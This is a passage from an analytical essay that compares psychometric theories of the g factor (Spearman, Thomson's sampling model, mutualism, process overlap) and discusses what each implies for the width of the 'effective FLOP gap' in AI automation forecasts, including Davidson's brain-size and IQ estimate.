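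Cosma Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggest a possible way round this. If one factor lies behind ten tests, a single number fixes all ten of a person's expected scores, so different people's scores fall along a line in a ten-dimensional space. If thousands of elements lie behind the tests, the expected scores can fall anywhere in that space. Shalizi, a statistician, offers this as an idea for someone to work out. An obvious difficulty is that Spearman allowed every test its own specific skill, and if those skills last from one testing to the next, they will also move people's expected scores off the line.

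### Shalizi's argument about factor analysis

Shalizi's better-known argument is that finding a general factor tells a researcher almost nothing new. In *Factor Models in Statistics*, he explains why using the Frobenius–Perron theorem, a result about tables of positive numbers. The theorem guarantees that a "general factor" will appear in any battery whose tests all correlate positively, as it did in the worked example with four tests. Shalizi also simulated test scores for imaginary people with some three thousand independent abilities, much as Thomson might have done, and factor analysis still found one strong general factor.

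The theorem guarantees that a general factor exists but not that it is large. If ten tests all correlate at 0.05, their first component explains only 14.5% of the variance, compared with 10% for ten unrelated tests. The size of the human g factor is therefore an empirical finding. But it is the same finding as the size of the average correlation, so it is not evidence about where the correlations come from.

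The blogger Dalliard replied to Shalizi in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*. On Dalliard's reading, Shalizi thinks that the positive manifold is an artefact of how psychologists build tests. If that were true, a test maker who ignored g and tried to measure several independent abilities should find many zero or negative correlations. The history of testing supports Dalliard. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a set of uncorrelated "primary mental abilities", but they turned out to correlate, and psychologists had to reintroduce a general factor above them.

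This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the correlations are an illusion, but it doesn't count against Thomson's theory, in which the correlations are real and would appear in any broad battery, including one designed to avoid them.

### Objections to the sampling theory

The usual case against Thomson comes from Jensen and from Eysenck (1987). The psychologists van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), summarise it in three objections:

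- If a test's g loading depends only on how many elements it uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. In the example above, a loading of 0.8 would require 64% of all the elements in the mind.
- Searching a display and searching one's memory look like unrelated tasks, but scores on them correlate strongly. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look closely related, but correlate only modestly.
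- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas random overlap implies that every ability should suffer a little.

These are good objections to the idea that tests draw at random from a pool of identical elements. The last one counts at least as strongly against one version of causal g. If people used the same general capacity for vocabulary and for mental rotation, damage to that capacity should not harm one and leave the other intact. Defenders of g can reply that damage that harms only one of them affects just the broad abilities beneath g, but then they need separate evidence that the general capacity exists.

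Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's theory is not really a rival to Spearman's but restates his ideas from another starting point, and points out that Thomson explicitly declined to claim that his model described how the mind physically works. The objection has some merit. If one added up a person's strengths on all 1,000 elements, the total would correlate with each test at √p, the test's loading, so it would do everything that Spearman's g does in the statistics. But no process in the mind uses this total, and the only way to raise it is to improve the elements themselves, so someone trying to build a mind with a high total would have no single capacity to build.

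### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that mental abilities correlate because they support one another while a child grows up. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. They compare this to an ecologist measuring the water quality, the number of fish and the variety of plants in many lakes and finding that the measures all correlate positively. Ecologists would more likely explain this by saying that the parts of a lake support one another than by proposing that some lakes have more of a general lake energy.

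They borrowed an equation from population biology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability i is growing at a given moment. The other terms are:

- xᵢ, the current level of ability i, and xⱼ, the current level of another ability j
- aᵢ, which sets how fast ability i grows
- Kᵢ, the level at which ability i would stop growing without help, because of limits such as the size of the brain system that supports it
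- Mᵢⱼ, which is how much ability j helps ability i
- Σ, an instruction to add up the help from all the other abilities

The first half of the right-hand side is growth that slows near a ceiling, and the second half is the help between abilities. Starting levels, growth rates and ceilings vary randomly from person to person and are independent across abilities. The pattern of help is the same for everyone.

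The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and let every ability grow until it stopped. When the abilities didn't help each other grow and their ceilings were independent, the final scores were uncorrelated and there was no general factor. When the ceilings instead correlated at 0.5, to represent causal g, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and one factor described them well. The result was the same when the ceilings were independent but every pair of abilities helped each other a little (M = 0.05). From the final scores alone, nobody could tell the last two populations apart.

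The reason is not hard to work out. Growth stops when the right-hand side of the equation reaches zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In the simulation the average ceiling was 3. With 15 other abilities each giving help of 0.05, an average ability settles at 12, four times the level it would reach alone. Solving the equations for all 16 abilities together shows that each final level is a weighted sum of all 16 ceilings, in which an ability's own ceiling counts six times as much as any other. Because these sums overlap, any two final levels correlate at 26/51, or 0.51. Mutualism is therefore much like Thomson's theory, since both treat every score as a sum of independent parts that other scores also contain. The difference is that the overlap arises during childhood in mutualism and while a person takes the tests in Thomson's theory.

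People with the same high average may have started with different limits on their abilities. One may have had an unusually high limit on memory, another on language, and a third may have had no low limits. The basic simulation produces a single factor with no broad abilities, which does not match real test batteries. When the researchers arranged the abilities in four groups, with strong help (0.08) inside each group and weak help (0.02) between groups, they obtained four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. The positive manifold remains even when some abilities hinder each other, as when two skills compete for the same hours of practice.

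The theory's weakness is that it needs abilities to help each other across quite different domains. Vocabulary plausibly helps reading, but it is less obvious that either does much for mental rotation.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, keep Thomson's idea that tests overlap but drop the random draws. They distinguish processes that serve one kind of content, such as words or shapes, from executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress tempting errors. Tests of every kind involve executive processes, so even tests with different content share them.

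One of their examples is a number puzzle. A person sees 2, 4, 8 and has to choose the next number from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Doubling gives 16, which is not an option. The solver has to abandon that rule and notice that the steps are 2 and 4, so the next could be 6, which gives 14. A psychologist would normally classify this as numerical reasoning, but nearly everyone who takes the test can do the arithmetic. The harder part is suppressing the first answer. Visual pattern puzzles need the same kind of suppression, which on this account is why the two kinds of test correlate strongly.

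The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In Thomson's model the elements add up, so strength in some makes up for weakness in others. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain but not between domains. In their model the chance of a right answer is a product:

chance of success = chance on the executive part × chance on the content part

Each chance rises along an S-shaped curve as a person's level on the relevant processes increases relative to the item's difficulty. Two people might manage the verbal part of an item 90% and 50% of the time. If both handle the executive part 95% of the time, their overall chances are about 86% and 48%, and the item separates them well. If both handle it only 30% of the time, their chances are 27% and 15%, and the executive bottleneck hides most of the difference in their verbal ability.

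In a group whose executive processes often fail, scores on all tests should depend mostly on those processes and correlate more strongly. Some studies find that g accounts for more of the variance among people with lower scores. Van der Maas and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2006 and thought the effect had not been replicated consistently.

Experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan illustrate such a bottleneck. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters from one side. Near the end of each trial, a sign told them whether to stay on that side or switch. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the task. This error was almost universal among people more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid reasoning, and very rare among those above average. When the experimenters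 pointed out the error on each trial, the same people performed normally. They understood the rule but did not keep it active during the task.

Evidence from brain injuries also fits this view. A 2010 study found that damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicts a loss of fluid IQ 6.5 times as large as the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain does. These are largely the regions that executive tasks activate.

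Kovacs and Conway deny that the executive processes are just g under another name, because there are several, they are separable, and no single one has to take part in every test. They compare g to general health or socioeconomic status, which usefully summarize many things that go together but do not cause them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) later conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities, not of a general one. The theory also explains why tests cluster. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe it, all tests use the same pool of general processes, but only tests with similar content also share specific ones.

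In *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), Gottfredson argued that the critique of g was misplaced and unnecessary because neither Eysenck nor Jensen ever took g for a single process. In her view, a theory has to explain why people rank in the same order on any complex task, and why different test batteries and populations yield the same g. She would like Kovacs and Conway to work out which features make a task complex, because those features reveal which processes it requires.

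If she is right, much of the dispute is about words. Defenders of g can use the term to mean a dimension along which people differ, and Kovacs and Conway do not object to such a dimension. But the argument from g to AI needs something that a developer could put into a machine, and Gottfredson concedes a good deal on that point in her reply.

### Evidence that might decide between them

According to van der Maas and colleagues, the best way to refute mutualism would be to find something measurable, in the brain or in behaviour, that correlates perfectly with g. A century of searching has turned up many modest correlates. One of the more promising, the integrity of the brain's white matter (the insulated fibres that connect its regions), explains about 10% of the variance in g. Even the tests that come closest to g fit a many-part account. Very simple mental tasks, which presumably involve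 few processes, correlate with IQ at less than 0.30. Working-memory tests, which require people to hold information while doing something else, are more complex and correlate with it at up to 0.80. The failure to find one cause is some evidence that there isn't one, though the cause might be a property of the brain that nobody can yet measure well.

Twin studies attribute 50 to 80% of the differences in IQ to genetic differences. This does not establish causal g, because g can be highly heritable without a single genetic cause. If separate sets of genes influence each of the 16 ceilings in the mutualism model, the general factor that emerges is heritable too. Thomson's elements could themselves be genes. Britt Anderson argued in 2001 that building the brain takes so many genes that any two mental tasks must share some of them, and that this is enough to make the tasks correlate. Geneticists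 have found no single gene with a strong effect on g. This is expected under all three accounts, but also under causal g if thousands of genes affect the one capacity.

One genetic pattern counts against pure mutualism. Tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, with a correlation above 0.5 in several datasets, as would be expected if genes act mainly through g. The mutualism simulations reproduced this pattern only when the researchers let the genetic influences on different ceilings correlate slightly, at 0.01 to 0.09. Such small correlations are enough because mutual help amplifies them, but they amount to a small common cause, and the researchers acknowledge that including them undermines the idea behind the model. A finer test would check whether individual gene variants affect each ability in proportion to its g loading, as they should if they act through one capacity,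 or unevenly, as they should if they act on separate processes that overlap.

Mutualism's most distinctive claims are about development. It predicts that abilities are nearly unrelated in infancy and become correlated as children grow. A 2005 study of babies aged 7 and 12 months found much weaker correlations than older children show. Scores from the first three years of life also barely predict scores at 18, while later childhood scores correlate with them at 0.40 to 0.80. The model reproduces this difference because a child's early level depends on starting points and growth rates, while the final level depends only on the ceiling for each ability and how much abilities help one another grow. But the simulation with causal g shows the same rise in correlations between abilities over time. Tests for babies also measure different things from tests for adults, which alone could weaken the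 correlations.

The direct way to test mutualism is to follow the same people for years and see whether a high score in one ability predicts larger gains in another, and vice versa. Peng and Kievit's 2020 review of such evidence discusses influences in both directions, for example between vocabulary and reading. These studies can show that one ability predicts later gains in another, but they can't easily rule out a third factor, such as a good school, that improves both. It would be more convincing to raise one ability through training or schooling and check whether the others improve. Kovacs and Conway doubt that the others would improve much, because they think learning spreads more easily within a domain than between domains. They therefore expect mutualism to explain the broad abilities better than the correlations between them. Mental processes could help each other develop in childhood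 and also overlap when adults take tests, so some mixture of the accounts is quite likely.

### The same mechanisms in AI

Krakauer applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. Correlations between the models' scores on different benchmarks are closer to causal g if they arise because the models share a way of working, such as the same network design and training objective, and closer to Thomson's account if they arise because the models learned from the same internet text.

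In the sampling version, the elements are the facts and small skills that a model picks up from its training data, and two tasks improve together to the extent that they need the same elements. In Thomson's example, a model that has mastered every element of one task has half of what it needs for another. If a model acquires elements at random, large tasks become possible at nearly the same time. Once it has 800 of the 1,000 elements, it will have about 400 of the 500 that any task needs, give or take a dozen or so. But real training data is far from random. It contains a lot of computer code and very little about, say, how a particular hospital ward handles its night shifts. A model would then be competent only where the data provides the elements it needs, and the breadth of its competence would depend on what developers chose to collect. This is close to Epoch AI's "contingent" reading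 of benchmark scores, its alternative to the "deep" one.

Mutualism in machines would mean that skills help a model acquire other skills, as when reading well makes it easier to learn from textbooks, or writing code lets a model check its own arithmetic. This has stronger implications for the effective FLOP gap, because help compounds. In the 16-ability model, an average ability ends at 12 when M is 0.05 and at 30 when M is 0.06, and its level grows without limit as M approaches one fifteenth. Van der Maas and colleagues consider unlimited growth unrealistic in people and avoid such values. Whether AI skills come near them is an open question, but if they do, a slight increase in M would raise every skill a lot. Mutual help also evens out weaknesses. If one ability has a ceiling of 1.5 and the others have 3, it ends at half their level without help, but at 10.3 against their 11.7 when M is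 0.05. Competence would therefore spread widely and at an increasing rate, provided the help crosses domains. If help stays mostly within domains, as Kovacs and Conway suspect it does in people, clusters of related skills would rise together, each at its own time.

A shared bottleneck could produce the most sudden spread of all. Suppose a model has nine-tenths of what it needs in law, accounting and programming, but keeps track of its goal through a long task only 30% of the time. By the product rule, it will succeed at about 27% of long tasks in each field. If developers raise the goal-keeping to 90%, success rises to 81% in all three fields at once. An observer might easily conclude that the model had acquired general intelligence, when it had gained only the one ability it lacked in all three. In a field where the model has only a tenth of the necessary knowledge, the same improvement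 raises success from 3% to 9%. The effect on the effective FLOP gap would depend on how many economically important tasks share the bottleneck and how many have obstacles of their own. A difficult obstacle in only a few of those tasks would keep the gap wide, however quickly the model improved at the rest.

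## The view that g measures differences between people and says nothing about thresholds

Spearman, Thomson and van der Maas disagree about why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but their theories all explain differences between people. The effective FLOP gap depends on how much compute an AI system needs before it can do a task at all. Some psychologists and some writers on AI think that differences between people and thresholds for doing a task are separate questions. If they are right, we could not infer anything about the width of the gap even if we knew that g was causal.

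### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In 2022 a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, who had a background in psychology complained that advocates of AI safety used the word "intelligence" too loosely. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied in the thread, *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (2022), that psychologists themselves use the word in at least two ways. Some mean the cognitive abilities that all people share. IQ researchers mean differences in ability between people, and g describes those differences. Miller thought that anyone who pictures general intelligence as a distinct mental faculty has seriously misread 120 years of research.

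Another participant pointed out that AI researchers may define intelligence differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls something intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Even the bacterium *E. coli* is slightly intelligent by this definition, because it swims in a straight line for longer when it senses more glucose. Miller agreed that Russell's definition was much closer to the abilities people share than to g. He objected to mixing the two, as people do when they imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. Test makers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve. On that curve, only one or two of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived should score above 200, and nobody knows what a score of 900 would describe.

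Because g concerns differences, it leaves out some of the most impressive things people can do. Nearly every adult can speak, so nearly everyone would get full marks on a test that asked only for one grammatical sentence. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so the test would add nothing to g. Vocabulary has a high g loading because some people know far more words than others, but the ability to learn words at all hardly shows up in the scores. Test makers drop questions that everyone gets right because those questions don't help rank people. An AI developer has to build the shared abilities as well as the ones that vary, and g gives almost no information about how hard the shared ones are to build.

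Some alignment researchers believe in a general human capacity but also distinguish it from g. They want to know what allows people, but not chimpanzees, to learn calculus and design dams without an instinct for either. They argue that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and that it would be strange to start by testing hundreds of pigeons for a general flying factor that predicts both how fast they fly and how tightly they turn.

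These researchers still count g as weak evidence for a general capacity, because they think IQ would probably not exist without one. But IQ does exist without one in Thomson's model, so even this modest claim needs an argument against that model. They put much more weight on the comparison between species, since humans are the only species that lands probes on Mars and also the only one that proves difficult theorems.

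### The football quotient

The LessWrong critic who answered Alexander's essay on intelligence considers differences between people rather than species, and compares IQ to a "football quotient", the sum of a footballer's marks for dribbling, shooting and other skills. This total would account for much of the difference between good and bad players, and might even be somewhat informative about basketball players. Two players could reach the same total in different ways, one because he is tall and heads the ball well, the other because he is fast and scores often, although he is hopeless in defence. The critic thinks IQ is similarly useful for people but unreliable for machines.

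To show why, the critic added a written test on the rules of football. Among American adults, scores on the written and physical tests would probably correlate moderately, because people who play the game learn its rules and people who watch it often play. The critic guessed in 2023 that GPT-4 would beat 99% of people on a hard written test and score zero on the physical one. A trained monkey might do passably on the physical test but would certainly fail the written one. The critic denied that GPT-4's lack of a body was the only problem. A model without long-term memory might pass the bar exam and still be unable to represent a client over several meetings.

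The critic's explanation is that people share an architecture. Almost everyone who takes a test has working eyesight, a long-term memory, a language, control of their muscles and some ability to pursue a goal. An AI system can lack any of these. The critic therefore thinks it makes sense to compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, but not to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

The critic's examples describe the AI models of 2023, but the claim about correlations doesn't depend on them. A small mathematical model makes that claim precise and shows how little we can learn about difficulty from a correlation.

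### A model in which one ability lies behind every task

Suppose that an AI system's score on task j is

score on task j = 50 + 10(θ − dⱼ) + noise

Here θ is the base-10 logarithm of the system's effective compute, so θ = 25 means 10²⁵ FLOP and each unit is one OOM. The task's difficulty, dⱼ, is on the same scale, and the pass mark is 50. A system whose θ equals a task's difficulty scores 50 on average, and each extra OOM adds 10 points. The noise, which represents luck and the quirks of a system's training, is independent for every task and has a standard deviation of 5 points. This is a very strong form of general ability, because θ raises every score at the same rate and nothing else affects scores systematically.

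Suppose we now test a large number of systems whose θ averages 25, with a standard deviation of 1. Differences in θ give each score a variance of 10², or 100, and the noise adds 5², or 25. Any two tasks share the first part, so they correlate at 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8. For five tasks, the first component has a size of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 and explains 84% of the variance, much more than the general factor psychologists find in people.

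None of these steps used dⱼ. A correlation depends on how far each score is from the average for its task, and difficulty changes only the average. For example, a teacher who takes 30 points off everyone's mathematics mark does not change the correlation between mathematics and French marks.

The table gives two sets of difficulties for the five tasks, with the score that an average system would get on each.

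| Task | Difficulty, narrow case | Average score | Difficulty, wide case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.5 | 55 | 21 | 90 |
| B | 24.75 | 52.5 | 23 | 70 |
| C | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| D | 25.25 | 47.5 | 27 | 30 |
| E | 25.5 | 45 | 29 | 10 |

If each task accounts for a fifth of all pay, the effective FLOP gap is the distance between A and E. It is 1 OOM in the narrow case and 8 OOMs in the wide case, roughly the ends of the range Davidson thought plausible. Every pair of tasks correlates at 0.8 in both cases, so the correlations alone, however accurate, cannot show whether the gap is tenfold or a hundred-millionfold.

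The size of the general factor does depend on which systems someone tests, even when the tasks stay the same. If θ has a standard deviation of only 0.5, perhaps because all the systems came out in the same year, the correlations drop to 0.5 and the first component explains 60% of the variance. If the standard deviation is 2, the correlations rise to 0.94 and the component explains 95%.

The football critic's argument also fits this model. Suppose two of the tasks are visual, and half of the systems have no image input and score 0 on both, whatever their θ. If all the tasks have a difficulty of 25, the correlation between a text task and a visual task falls from 0.8 to about 0.17. The two visual tasks correlate at 0.98, because both scores depend mainly on whether the system has image input. There is no longer a strong single general factor. So the critic is right that systems with different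 parts need not show a strong g, which removes one reason to apply step 1 of the analogy to machines. But a system with image input would still pass all the tasks at the same level of compute, so the weak general factor isn't evidence of a wide gap either.

The critic overstates what a shared architecture explains. A part that works equally well in everyone adds the same amount to everyone's score, so it cannot make scores correlate. People need the same parts for tests to compare them sensibly, but to explain the correlations, something must also vary between people and affect many tests. That could be causal g, Thomson's overlapping elements, abilities that strengthen each other, or small differences in how well people's neurons work.

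### Tasks that fall together without a general factor

Tasks can also become achievable at the same time when no general ability exists. Suppose the five tasks need five unrelated skills and a hundred AI systems come out in one year. Each system is randomly a little better than average at some skills and a little worse at others. Scores on different tasks are then uncorrelated, so there is no general factor.

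Suppose also that the five tasks are equally difficult and that developers invest equally in all five skills, so that the average level of each skill rises by the equivalent of one OOM a year. All five average scores would then reach the pass mark at the same time. AI would go from doing none of this work to doing all of it within months, even though a psychologist who tested the hundred systems would find no g.

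The psychologist would reach a different conclusion by testing systems from ten successive years together. If a system's skills typically differ from its year's average by 3 points and the noise is again 5 points, any two tasks would correlate at about 0.96, because later systems would be better at everything. Pooling systems from different years can therefore produce a strong general factor from unrelated skills, as long as developers keep improving all of them. The strength of that factor would reflect how much the averages had risen over the decade, and would still not show whether the tasks were equally hard.

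### Floors and ceilings

Strictly, correlations contain no information about difficulty only if scores can rise and fall without limit. Real scores usually run from 0 to 100%. In the wide case, a system two OOMs below average would score −10 on task E if there were no floor, but the lowest possible score is 0. The floor compresses the scores on task E, which weakens its correlations with other tasks.

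Pass-or-fail scores show the effect most clearly. Suppose that θ alone decides whether a system passes, and that 90% of systems pass one task while 10% pass another. The two results correlate at only 0.11. If 50% passed each task, the results would correlate perfectly. Tasks of similar difficulty therefore tend to cluster, and a factor analysis may report a cluster as a separate ability. Psychometricians have long known about this problem and call such clusters difficulty factors.

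Average scores or pass rates show directly which tasks are about equally hard, so there would be little point in working backwards from these distortions to find out, though it is possible in principle. Both methods also fail for tasks far beyond current systems. In the wide case, only about one system in 6,000 would pass task E, so a sample of a hundred would probably contain none. There would then be no variation to correlate, and the results would look the same whether the difficulty of task E was 29 or 40. But the width of the effective FLOP gap depends most on the tasks that no system can do yet.

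### Differences between people and changes within a person

The model assumes that θ describes both how systems differ from one another and how a single system changes when a developer gives it more compute. Psychologists who work with g similarly face the question of whether a difference between people also shows what would happen if one person's g changed. If Anna outscores Ben because she has more g, it seems natural to think that raising Ben's g would raise all his scores too.

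A latent variable is a quantity, such as g, that researchers infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. The usual model treats each person's value as constant and uses differences in that value to explain why people's scores differ. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that one can defend the claim that differences in g cause differences in scores between people, but that the model supports no claim about what g does inside one person. One of their reasons is that causes have to vary along with their effects, and each person's g is constant in the model.

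Their example is Einstein taking an IQ test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries some rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers the name Fibonacci, and writes 13. The process involves perception, memory and insight, but "intelligence" does nothing at any point. Saying that Einstein would have scored lower with the intelligence of a fruit fly only reports a difference between people and fruit flies.

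Borsboom and colleagues argue that if intelligence were shorthand for how well all those steps go, it would mean different things for different people. Two equally intelligent men may both fail a puzzle, one because he can't remember the patterns and the other because he can't rotate them in his mind. This fits the many-part theories of g well, but it doesn't refute causal g, because one capacity might still affect every step.

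Nobody has shown that raising one person's g would have the same effect as replacing that person with someone whose g is higher. For height, the equivalence is easy to check, because a person in platform shoes can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could.

The two kinds of comparison can even give opposite results. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. Anyone who types faster than usual will make more mistakes, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they are more skilled.

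Peter Molenaar and his colleagues used simulations to show how badly factor analysis can mislead on this point. They simulated people whose scores varied over time in different ways. One person's scores followed a single factor, while other people's needed two, three or four. When the researchers compared these people with each other, as a psychologist would, a single factor described the differences well enough, even though most of the individuals' scores needed more than one. This can happen because comparisons across people depend partly on each person's average level, and those averages can fit a single factor however each person's scores vary from day to day.

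Molenaar borrowed the term "ergodic" from thermodynamics to describe when the two kinds of analysis agree, according to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*. A process is ergodic if observing one member of a group for a very long time gives the same statistics as observing every member once. About 16% of people have an IQ score above 115, so if IQ were ergodic, every person would score above 115 on about 16% of occasions. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that results about differences between people apply to individuals only in rare cases that meet strict conditions.

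Even Jensen, who defended g for decades, accepted part of this view. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, a 2009 chapter by Borsboom and three co-authors, quotes Jensen as saying that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in a single person, but that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1". The chapter adds that he was inconsistent, since he also said that a person's g helps determine their success at work.

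The chapter also describes two teams of extraterrestrials who study cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds a fuel system, a transmission and a cooling system. The other looks at thousands of cars from outside and concludes that they differ in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both teams are right. Sporty cars do tend to have more cylinders, and the word is useful to a buyer. But sportiness is not a component, and an engineer who wanted to make a car sportier would have to know about engines. In the chapter the story is about personality, but it fits g and machines at least as well, because a developer who learned everything about g from human scores would still not know what to build.

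Few studies have tested people often enough to directly compare how scores vary together within one person and how they vary together between people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested 101 adults aged 20 to 31 on nine tasks of memory and mental speed, on about a hundred days over six months. They could then calculate, for each person, whether a good day on one task was also a good day on the others.

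The researchers measured how evenly the nine tasks contributed to the first component, on a scale where 3 means that all nine contribute equally. Comparisons between people scored 2.93. Within a person, the average was 2.08, and it dropped to 1.06 when the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. They also tried to predict a person's result on one task from the other eight on the same day. After they removed the trends, guessing that the person would do as well as usual worked at least as well as using the pattern found between people for nearly all of the tasks.

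The result is good evidence that g describes people's day-to-day changes poorly. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone's abilities changed a lot, because the daily changes in a healthy young adult are small. The battery also had no reasoning tests, which the researchers thought unsuitable for so many repetitions. The figure for the raw scores was larger because practice improved performance on many tasks over the same months, which produced part of the general factor within a person. The pooled AI systems in the example above had a general factor for a similar reason.

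Some philosophers and psychologists think Borsboom went too far. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable must be a cause within individuals if it is a cause at all. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions that users of such models make. Borsboom's later work is also more permissive. He and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned largely by comparing people that smoking causes cancer. They argue that patterns between people, such as the positive manifold, can rule out some theories about what happens within a person, even though they can't single out the correct one. For example, a theory in which every gain in one ability brings an equal loss in another would have trouble explaining the positive manifold.

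The objection is weaker for AI than for g, because a developer can directly increase a model's effective compute. But most comparisons involve systems from different developers, and those with the most compute also tend to have more data and staff. Some of the advantage that seems to come from compute will come from the data and staff instead, in which case a developer who increased compute alone would gain less than the comparisons suggest.

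### What a general factor would still settle

A defender of the analogy can concede all of this about thresholds and still find a use for the general factor. If one quantity predicts performance on every task, then the width of the gap depends only on how difficulties are distributed. Without such a quantity, a forecaster must also predict how fast each skill will improve. Suppose that five tasks are equally difficult and that AI is 3 OOMs short of all of them. If four of the skills improve by one OOM a year and the fifth by a quarter of an OOM, because few developers care about it, AI will master the first four tasks after three years and the last after twelve. In the model with a single θ, it would master all five at the same time.

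This point rules out one of the two ways the gap could be wide, and it makes any measurement of difficulty far more useful, including researchers' measurements on AI benchmarks.

Average scores make the general factor more useful. So far the model has assumed that every task gains 10 points per OOM, but compute may affect some tasks more than others. If the average score on a task is 30 and it gains 10 points per OOM, AI will need 2 more OOMs to reach the pass mark. If the task gains only 2 points per OOM, it will need 10. With the same noise as before, the first task would have a loading of 0.89 on θ and the second a loading of 0.37. So if AI does badly on a task with a low loading, it may need many more OOMs to pass. But very noisy scores also lower a task's loading, and estimating the number of OOMs requires the average scores as well.

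The reply holds only for tasks that someone has tested. Researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark, and much paid work is neither. Finding a general factor across fifty benchmarks gives some reason to expect it to extend to another benchmark, but much less reason to expect it to extend to managing a difficult client for a month. The relation between compute and scores may also change at levels of compute that nobody has tried.

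The gap is narrow only if the tasks' difficulties lie close together, and any case for that has to rest on the nature of the tasks. The alignment researchers who separate general intelligence from g argue that people underestimate how much mental work different tasks have in common. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would see little connection between steering a ship and working at a forge. Both depend on breaking a plan into smaller steps and correcting movements along the way, so a brain that improved at these would improve at both. If most valuable tasks overlap as much as driving a blue car and driving a red one, a system that can do some of them needs very little more to do the rest.

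The same researchers admit that tasks do not always overlap like this. Engineers built programs that play Go better than any human but can do almost nothing else. Correlations between people cannot show how much of the economy resembles the cars and how much resembles Go, because that depends on the jobs themselves. Other human evidence could help by showing what level of ability people need for different kinds of work and how much extra brain it takes to get from one level to the next.

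## What brain size and IQ imply about the compute needed for full automation

People with bigger brains tend to get slightly higher IQ scores. In 2023 Davidson used this to estimate the effective FLOP gap, the extra effective compute that separates AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work from AI able to do all of it. He estimated a gap of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude, well below the 4 he chose in the end. Because IQ enters the forecast as a number, readers can check each step of the argument without first settling what g is.

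### Davidson's calculation

The reasoning, which Davidson took largely from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, goes as follows.

1. A brain that is 10% bigger gives a person about 5 more IQ points.
2. Ten times bigger is about 24 successive increases of 10%, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 10. At 5 points each, a tenfold bigger brain is worth about 120 points.
3. About 120 points is enough to go from doing less than 20% of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it.
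4. An AI model that does ten times as much computation per second gains as much as a brain that is ten times bigger.
5. Training the bigger model takes 10 or 100 times as much compute, so the gap is 1 or 2 OOMs.

The two answers in step 5 come from two ways of comparing a brain with a model. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model's training data should grow in proportion to its size. A model ten times bigger then does ten times the work on each example and sees ten times as many examples, which multiplies the training compute by 100. But a person with a bigger brain does not learn from more experience than anyone else. If the right comparison is the compute a brain uses while it learns, a tenfold increase is enough.

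The *Takeoff speeds report* uses slightly different numbers: 4.5 IQ points for a 10% increase in brain size and about 110 points for a tenfold increase, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson offers this range as an intuition for how much of the world's work people at different IQs could do. If a range of 70 to 125 were wide enough, the gap would halve. On the lifetime-learning comparison, it would be about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly three times the compute.

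Davidson's reviewer favoured the smaller answer in step 5. Across species, animals with more cortical neurons seem to spend longer learning. The reviewer notes in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that cats, with 250 million cortical neurons, take two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while humans, with 16.3 billion, take eight months. But the reviewer knew of no such pattern among people with brains of different sizes.

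Step 4 also relies on brain volume being a fair measure of computing power, which holds fairly well across primates. Among people, though, bigger brains seem to have less densely packed neurons, so it takes about 13% more volume to get 10% more neurons. Correcting for this would raise Davidson's figure from 4.5 to 5.8 points per 10%, but he omitted the correction to be cautious.

### How closely brain size and IQ go together

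Step 1 depends on the correlation between brain volume and IQ, and estimates have fallen as samples have grown. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) traces the decline. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. Later reviews that pooled many studies found 0.37, then 0.29, then 0.24 in 2015, with 8,036 people. Researchers had been more likely to publish strong results. In the 2015 review, published correlations averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17.

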